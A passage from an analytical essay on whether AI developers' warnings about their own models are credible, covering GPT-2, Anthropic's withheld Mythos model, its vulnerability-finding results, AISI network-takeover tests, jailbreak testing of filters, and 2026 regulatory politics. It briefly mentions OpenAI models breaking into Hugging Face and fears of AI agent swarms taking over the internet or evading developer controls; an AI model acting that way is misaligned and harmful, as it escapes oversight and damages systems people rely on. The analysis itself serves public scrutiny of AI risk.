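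That alone would be weak reassurance, since the most successful fake text goes unnoticed. The full model's release was a better test. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published a copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and in November OpenAI published the original. Anyone could then run the model without filters, and no flood of fake news followed. People later used far more capable language models for spam and propaganda, so OpenAI had identified a real danger but expected it too early.

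The engineer Chip Huyen, then at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because others could easily repeat the work, but might set a useful precedent. The release mostly gave sceptics a standard example of a false alarm. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, went on to co-found Anthropic, so comparison with the earlier release was hard to avoid when Anthropic withheld a model seven years later.

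### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The stated danger was the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker crash or take over a computer) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

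Their best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps in the data that another computer had confirmed receiving. An attacker could send a number so far out of range that the arithmetic wrapped around, like a car's mileage counter returning to zero. The system then treated the number as both too low and too high, deleted the only entry in the list, tried to add to the deleted entry and crashed. The successful run cost less than $50, but the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

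Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. This claim matters most for uplift, because experts could already find such flaws, only more slowly. But it is an anecdote, not a controlled trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran in biology.

Anthropic expected AI to favour defenders in the long run but thought attackers could gain the advantage first if developers released such models carelessly. To give defenders a head start, it set up the programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security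 groups. By June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. Rathod (2026) calls the decision a judgement call, which is consistent with the policy, whose list of dangers omits cyberattacks by criminals. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold for judging either that decision or the later one to release a similar model.

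### What Anthropic published and what it kept secret

In April more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers, so Anthropic instead published hashes of some of its secret reports. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Changing a single letter of the document changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw. Readers could then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April, though this would not prove that the flaw was serious.

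For the seriousness of the flaws, Anthropic relied on outside contractors, who had checked 198 reports by April and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. It gave much fuller figures on May 22, in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself:

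| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but reviewers confirmed only 62 percent as high or critical in severity. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 flaws and projected nearly 3,900 serious ones. The projection assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, so it may be too high if reviewers started with the most alarming cases.

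Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has followed Anthropic's public ledger since it opened in May. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), he complained that Anthropic had added nothing to it by late July, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic later updated the ledger, and Garrity reviewed the new entries in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of 26,153 suspected flaws, 2,736 had reached the ledger and maintainers had fixed 202. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, and he could not reconcile the two figures. Among the flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings.

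Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90 percent of the checked flaws are real, partly because the ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the 245 withdrawn findings are about 9 percent of the ledger, roughly as Anthropic's claim implies, and most of the rest are still awaiting a decision. His evidence on severity is stronger. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, said in April that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". There are now that many suspected flaws, but not yet that many confirmed ones.

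### Independent tests and expert opinion

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview directly. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

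A 30 percent success rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying, since five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In AISI's tests in May, a newer version captured the same network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

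The developer Simon Willison (2026) thought AISI's first results supported Anthropic's claims. According to The Decoder, he had already said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution to be justified this time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said the AI-written bug reports he received had suddenly gone from obvious rubbish to real findings. His remark supports Anthropic's view of where AI was heading, but it doesn't show that Mythos was unusually dangerous, because people were producing those reports with other models.

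The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. He also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from the user. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, he called it "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust figures they could not check.

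Schneier's comparison was fair for the April version of Mythos, but AISI published its retest on the same day as his first post, and the newer Mythos did better than GPT-5.5. The smaller model is also a weaker counterexample than it seems, because a model that needs no guidance helps a novice much more than an expert who could guide a smaller one, and Anthropic was worried about novices too. According to Garrity, however, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, confirmed only one.

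### When others got similar models

GPT-5.5 was generally available by May 13, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Claw Times, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has three levels: the standard model, a version with looser limits for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure. GPT-5.5-Cyber will help with simulated attacks that the standard model would refuse. OpenAI therefore controlled access mainly by removing safeguards for vetted users, whereas Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public.

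On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic described Fable 5 as safe for general use because filters pass risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It also keeps records of all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters removed, went only to selected defenders. Soon afterwards Anthropic took both models offline because of a government order that it disputed (Fortune, 2026), and it later restored them.

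Anthropic had some evidence for its change of mind. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would reliably defeat the filters, and found none, though AISI made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic had been working on the filters for months, so a real improvement is plausible. But it had not said beforehand what result would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards had improved and how much Anthropic had relaxed its standard.

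OpenAI gave a different reason for limiting GPT-5.6 on June 26. Around 20 companies had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was acting at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from defenders and others. It also reported that Sol, the strongest version, remained below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol had found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working exploit on its own.

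This makes GPT-5.6 a poor example of a developer declaring its own model too dangerous. OpenAI said uncertainty about misuse was one reason for a gradual release, but it wanted to sell the model widely within weeks. On one test of exploit writing, OpenAI found that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview and produced only about a third as much text. So a competitor had a model in the same class less than three months after Anthropic's announcement.

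### The attacks of autumn 2026

For months the expected wave of attacks did not appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that experts had seen no comparable rise in attacks by late September. On November 3 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, but officials had still seen no matching increase in the exploitation of flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

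Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible if the agency was counting different things, or if reports of the autumn's incidents took time to arrive. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software agents that security teams had built to test their own defences. The attackers ran these agents on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little.

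The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new. The agents typically found a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection between programs, which they could locate in minutes. They were also noisy, and so easy to detect. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Attacks don't need to be novel to do damage. By SaferAI's formula, more attempts mean more expected harm, even if each is no more likely to succeed. The autumn's events therefore support the general warning that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent. They are much weaker evidence about Mythos, because Anthropic specifically feared that attackers would find unknown flaws and write sophisticated exploits for them. Capabilities have meanwhile kept rising. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced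 on December 1 that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, which had no deliberately planted flaw.

### Why the attacks don't settle it

A warning about a release is a claim about what would happen if the developer released the model immediately, which nobody can observe if the developer withholds it. Suppose a reader thinks the warning has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, an immediate release has an 80 percent chance of causing a wave of attacks. If it is wrong, a wave still has a 20 percent chance of happening for other reasons.

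If the developer releases the model and no wave comes, the reader's confidence in the warning should fall from 50 to 20 percent. Suppose instead that the developer withholds the model, and that withholding it would cut the chance of a wave from 80 to 30 percent if the warning is right. A year without a wave then lowers the reader's confidence only to 47 percent, because such a year is almost as likely after a successful precaution as after a false alarm. GPT-2 was easier to judge because OpenAI eventually published it without any filters.

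A wave of attacks can be just as uninformative. If, because attackers have other models, a wave is about as likely whether or not the warning about Mythos was right, then seeing one shouldn't change anyone's mind about Mythos. The NCSC's account of cheap open models and resold access suggests this may be the case.

One explanation for the quiet summer, which researchers can still test, is that defenders used their head start to patch the flaws. This is plausible for large companies. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. It is much less plausible for open-source software, where maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by May 22. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A patch also protects only those who install it, and it can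 show attackers where the flaw was. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

When Fable 5 went on sale in June, many of the flaws were still open. Perhaps its filters kept attackers from finding them, or attackers had easier targets, or the flaws were harder to use than their ratings implied. Each explanation has different consequences for the next release, and the number of attacks alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

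Garrity counted 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI's help. By the middle of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general. They had exploited only one of the 126 published flaws that he traced to Anthropic's findings. He concludes that the danger was overhyped but not imaginary.

His figures show that attackers are not unusually drawn to flaws found by AI once those flaws are public. They can't show what attackers would have done with Mythos, because a flaw usually becomes public only after the software's maker has had time to fix it, so his sample consists mostly of flaws that defenders reached first. His count may also miss some exploitation, because evidence of it tends to appear late and the count ends before the autumn.

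A better comparison would match programs that Glasswing partners scanned with similar unscanned programs and track attacks on both. It would still be imperfect because Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important and who could afford good security. Researchers could also record how often other people independently found flaws that Anthropic was still keeping secret. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If such cases are common, withholding a model gives defenders little extra time.

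### How to make a warning testable

A developer could make its next warning much easier to judge by committing to a forecast. With invented numbers, the forecast might read: "If a model that can capture AISI's 32-step network becomes available without working filters, we see a 70 percent chance that, over the following six months, attackers will exploit more than 300 newly published flaws within a month of each flaw's publication. If no such model becomes available, we see a 20 percent chance." Garrity counted about 200 such flaws in the first half of 2026, close to his figures for 2024 and 2025, which gives the forecast a baseline.

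The forecast specifies a capability that outsiders can test, a harm they can count, a period and two probabilities. It doesn't depend on the developer releasing its own model. Anthropic expects competitors to reach the same level, and if an open model does, the first half of the forecast applies. But a count of newly published flaws would have missed most of the attacks that the NCSC described, because those used old, familiar weaknesses. A developer that fears such attacks would need to forecast incidents or losses instead.

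A single outcome could not prove a 70 percent forecast wrong, but several would start to show whether a developer always exaggerates. If the predicted event does not happen, the Brier score gives a 70 percent forecast a penalty of 0.49 and a 20 percent forecast a penalty of 0.04.

Anthropic's hashes left the company free to miss its own deadlines, so evidence about capabilities needs a firmer commitment. Anthropic could give the sealed reports to AISI or another outside body with instructions to publish them on a fixed date unless the flaws were still dangerous. It should also state in advance what would persuade it to release the model, such as a named team of experts failing to get past the filters in 500 hours. If Anthropic had stated such a condition by May 22, anyone could have checked whether it had been met by June 9.

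## Do AI companies gain from warning about their own products?

AI companies can gain from warning about their own products, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably have, mainly through their reputation for responsibility and their influence over new rules. Their warnings are therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same warnings from someone who doesn't stand to gain. The warnings may still be true, and in 2026 both companies also delayed work on new models, an expensive step that suggests they weren't only seeking publicity.

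### How a warning could pay

A warning about an AI model can also advertise it, because buyers and investors learn from the warning how capable the model is. A model that can break into any operating system, for example, can also find the flaws in a customer's software. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. He was complaining about outside critics, such as those who assumed that social media companies could control people's behaviour. A developer that warns about its own model makes both the boast and the criticism itself.

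Talking about danger can also make a company look more responsible than its rivals. Amodei acknowledges this benefit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it may well make the industry safer. But if a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers, a company gives up little by earning one.

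Selective access, such as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, brings a smaller gain. A developer that calls a model too dangerous for the public can choose which companies get it first.

Rules could bring a larger and more lasting gain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. A few firms stand to gain enough to organise for it, while each customer loses too little to fight back. Stigler said firms also want government to protect them from newcomers, and noted that the American airline regulator had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The cost of compliance could also help keep newcomers out of AI. If an outside test of a model cost $20 million, one test would take 0.04 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion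 a year and 10 percent for one that earns $200 million.

AI companies can gain from warning about their products without anyone lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted them because they closed legal competitors for a day. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Similarly, an AI company can have safety researchers who want a rule for the reasons they give and a sales department that profits from it.

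Finally, a debate about future catastrophes may leave less attention for present harms, for which victims could already sue.

To judge whether a company believes its own warning, it helps to look at what the warning costs. Michael Spence, also an economist, explained in 1973 why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful, since able people find it easier to get one. In the same way, an action reveals that a company is sincere if

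cost to a sincere company < gain from being believed < cost to an insincere company

Letting inspectors in does more harm to a company that has something to hide. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of insincere ones would publish an essay about danger, the essay should raise the reader's confidence that the company is sincere only from 50 to 53 percent. If 50 percent of sincere companies and 10 percent of insincere ones would delay a profitable model, a delay should raise that confidence from 50 to 83 percent.

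### What companies and their staff asked for in 2026

In early June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause the development of advanced AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026), within about two weeks Anthropic and OpenAI had both published warnings, released new flagship models and filed confidentially to go public. More detailed requests followed over the next six months.

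| Date | Document | What it asks for | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10 | Amodei's essay and Anthropic's legislative proposal | Outside tests for models above a computing threshold, and government power to block or reverse a release | Large developers, especially those that test less today |
| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier", signed by company staff | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development | Mostly governments, since no company has to slow down yet |
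| September 8 | Jacob Coxon's resignation post | A pause in development | All frontier developers and their shareholders |
| September 12 | Amodei's essay on slowing down | Evaluators inside each company, shared limits on pace among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments | Anthropic first, then its competitors and their customers |
| October 16 (leaked) | Anthropic's draft bill | Regular outside evaluations, and power to block a model that poses an imminent risk | Developers, and the public if the power comes too late |
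| November 30 | Amodei's second essay on slowing down | Laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, self-improvement and pace | Mainly the developers that automate research fastest |

The June proposal covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares it to the way American regulators certify aircraft. A government agency or a private organisation authorised by the government could run the tests. Small companies would fall below the computing threshold, so any barrier to entry would mostly affect firms rich enough to train a frontier model. Anthropic already runs many such tests and would have less to change than some competitors. Developers of open-weight models would find the rules hardest to comply with, because they cannot withdraw a model after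 releasing it.

"Pacing the Frontier" asks for much less. Mowshowitz gives the letter's full text and 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and their companies endorsed it. By one count he quotes, the signatories included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Most signatories do not want a pause now, judging by what Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026) for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter played down the danger. The letter is good evidence that worry is widespread among senior researchers, but the companies gave up almost nothing by endorsing it.

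Coxon's resignation was a more costly signal. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a post viewed more than 115 million times, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had little to gain from a post that attacked both companies. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on.

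Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for slower development. In January he had dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay does not ask anyone to stop training models. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the evaluators, and made the rest depend on other companies and governments.

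Altman agreed within a day and promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Amodei also wanted a narrow exemption from American antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety together. Antitrust law exists partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product can charge more for it. A joint slowdown could therefore improve safety and raise profits while leaving customers with higher prices and a longer wait for better models.

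On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. (Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) He also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to help improve future models. Anthropic can keep using the previous model for that work, so the wait slows it down less than it might seem to. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

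A limit on pace and a ceiling on capability would benefit different companies. If everyone slows down by the same amount, a company that is six months ahead stays ahead, whereas a ceiling lets the others catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Anthropic was winning the race in September, so a limit on pace would suit Anthropic and a ceiling would suit OpenAI. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the limit Amodei wants on self-improvement could constrain Anthropic most.

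### The case against the companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that he has since blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks's accusation implies a plot, which is hard to prove. Karpf's argument is stronger because he accepts that Amodei is sincere. He argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

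Karpf expects even the embedded evaluators to fail. Banks have supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Amodei's November essay proposes making such evaluators a legal requirement, which partly answers Karpf's objection, but a law would not close the pay gap.

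Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence for the capture theory than any of the essays. Politico obtained the confidential text, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. This list omits automated research, the fourth danger in the June proposal. The bill would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

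The bill sets a low bar for damage but a high one for probability. Its threshold of 50 is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But a court might not count even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss as imminent. Most of the catastrophes that Anthropic warns about are unlikely in any given month, so the government might have no power to act on those warnings until it was too late.

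Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that by circulating a bill, a company shows what it would settle for. By November 30, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Critics seem to have changed at least the company's public position.

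Another complaint is that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this complaint to the Associated Press, citing military AI systems that help to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has criticized Anthropic's safety policies since the first one appeared for concentrating on possible catastrophes and neglecting the ordinary errors and misuse of today's chatbots. People have already used Claude to commit fraud and to steal Mexican government data.

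The charge fits Anthropic's draft bill better than Amodei's writing. His June essay also discusses lost jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons at length, but the bill's power to block a model covers only large disasters. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. That would not require a new law that the companies help to write.

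Defenders of open-weight models worry about who ends up in control. In July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter that Microsoft had organised, and OpenAI joined later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's main argument that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a few closed providers become single points of failure. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an internal OpenAI model, gives this some support. But many signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, so they gain when more companies run AI models.

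Anthropic did not sign. It replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Such a crackdown might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it would also protect Anthropic's product from cheap imitations. This is one of the clearest cases where the company's safety argument and commercial interest coincide.

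The harshest attack came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, made three specific charges, as Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports:

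- **Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage.** The prospectus and the warnings largely bear this out. Amodei concedes a "real tension" between leading the field and slowing it down, but thinks a leader can do more to improve the industry.
- **Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February.** It did drop its promise to hold to a fixed standard whatever competitors did.
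- **Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.** The record here is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to remove a power to act before harm had happened, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill. Anthropic supported later transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The statement says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it sells itself as the safe company. That is a fair complaint about branding. But the statement doesn't compare how dangerous the companies are, so readers would be misled if they took it as a ranking.

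### The replies

People with nothing to sell have given similar warnings for decades. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control eventually. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives from Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, but so did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. Many of the people who signed the November statement against Anthropic also think AI could be catastrophic. Companies therefore can't have invented the fear as an advertisement, though they can still choose how and when to use it. (Academics and campaigners can gain grants, donations or attention from warnings as well, but they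 don't profit from sales of the models.)

The leaders of both companies also warned about AI before they had such products. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. This early record makes it unlikely that either man made up his concern to sell a chatbot. It is less useful for judging what they said in 2026, when both had far more money at stake.

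Anthropic can also point to losses. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Futurism reported that officials were threatening to cut the company off. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for some of its principles, but weaker evidence that it believes its models could cause a catastrophe, because the dispute was about how the government could use them.

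Nolan describes a different kind of loss, when American export controls kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for weeks. A company that tells officials its model is strategically important risks such controls, so the warnings may have contributed. But Anthropic disputed the order, and a loss that a company neither expected nor accepted is weak evidence about its sincerity.

### Who gains from playing the danger down

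People who reject the warnings have interests too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). This argument helps developers and investors who want fewer rules, and it also helps Anthropic argue for keeping advanced chips out of China.

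Like the weakest arguments about extinction, Bessent's argument sets an almost unlimited loss against every other consideration and gives no probability. It also assumes that China would refuse any agreement, which nobody has tested. One small piece of evidence suggests otherwise. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) records that the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. One executive can't speak for the Chinese government, but his signature is some reason to ask China before assuming it would refuse.

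Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Coxon's lost shares and the private worries of staff at both companies make it hard to believe that the people giving these warnings are knowingly lying, whatever the true level of danger. Amodei has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but Trump also has a political reason to dismiss it, because AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth and he has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success.

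"Doomer" is a looser insult, and people on both sides use it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. That can be a fair criticism of how someone argues, but it doesn't show that a particular estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe is wrong.

More money has gone into opposing state regulation than Anthropic has given to support it. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. It supports a single national standard instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates who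 favour the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI rules.

Brockman gave his money as an individual, and a person can oppose state laws and still want a strong federal one. But if his side defeats the state laws and Congress then does nothing, there will be very few rules. His donations are a reason to look closely at what OpenAI does about specific bills, including those that would enact the limits he and Altman proposed in November.

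### Telling belief from salesmanship

A company can profit from a warning that is true, as smoke alarm makers do when they warn about fires. Sincere warnings can also be inaccurate. OpenAI probably believed what it said about GPT-2 in 2019, but it was years too early. The companies' motives are mainly useful for deciding how much to rely on their word when nobody can check the evidence.

Critics often argue that a company that really feared its product would stop making it. This doesn't follow if the company thinks a competitor would simply take over. Anthropic gave this reason in June for not pausing alone, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", as quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Economists call such a situation a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, higher numbers are better for the company:

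| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company is better off racing whatever its rival does. If both race, each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A sincere company with these preferences would race while asking for a rule that binds everyone. An insincere one would also race and might say the same things in public, but it would try to weaken any rule that came close to passing. So a company's lobbying on an actual bill is a better test of its sincerity than its decision to keep building.

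The numbers also depend on a company's priorities. A company that cared more about the danger than about its position might place a higher value on slowing down even if its rivals did not, as Coxon in effect decided to do.

| What a sincere company would do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
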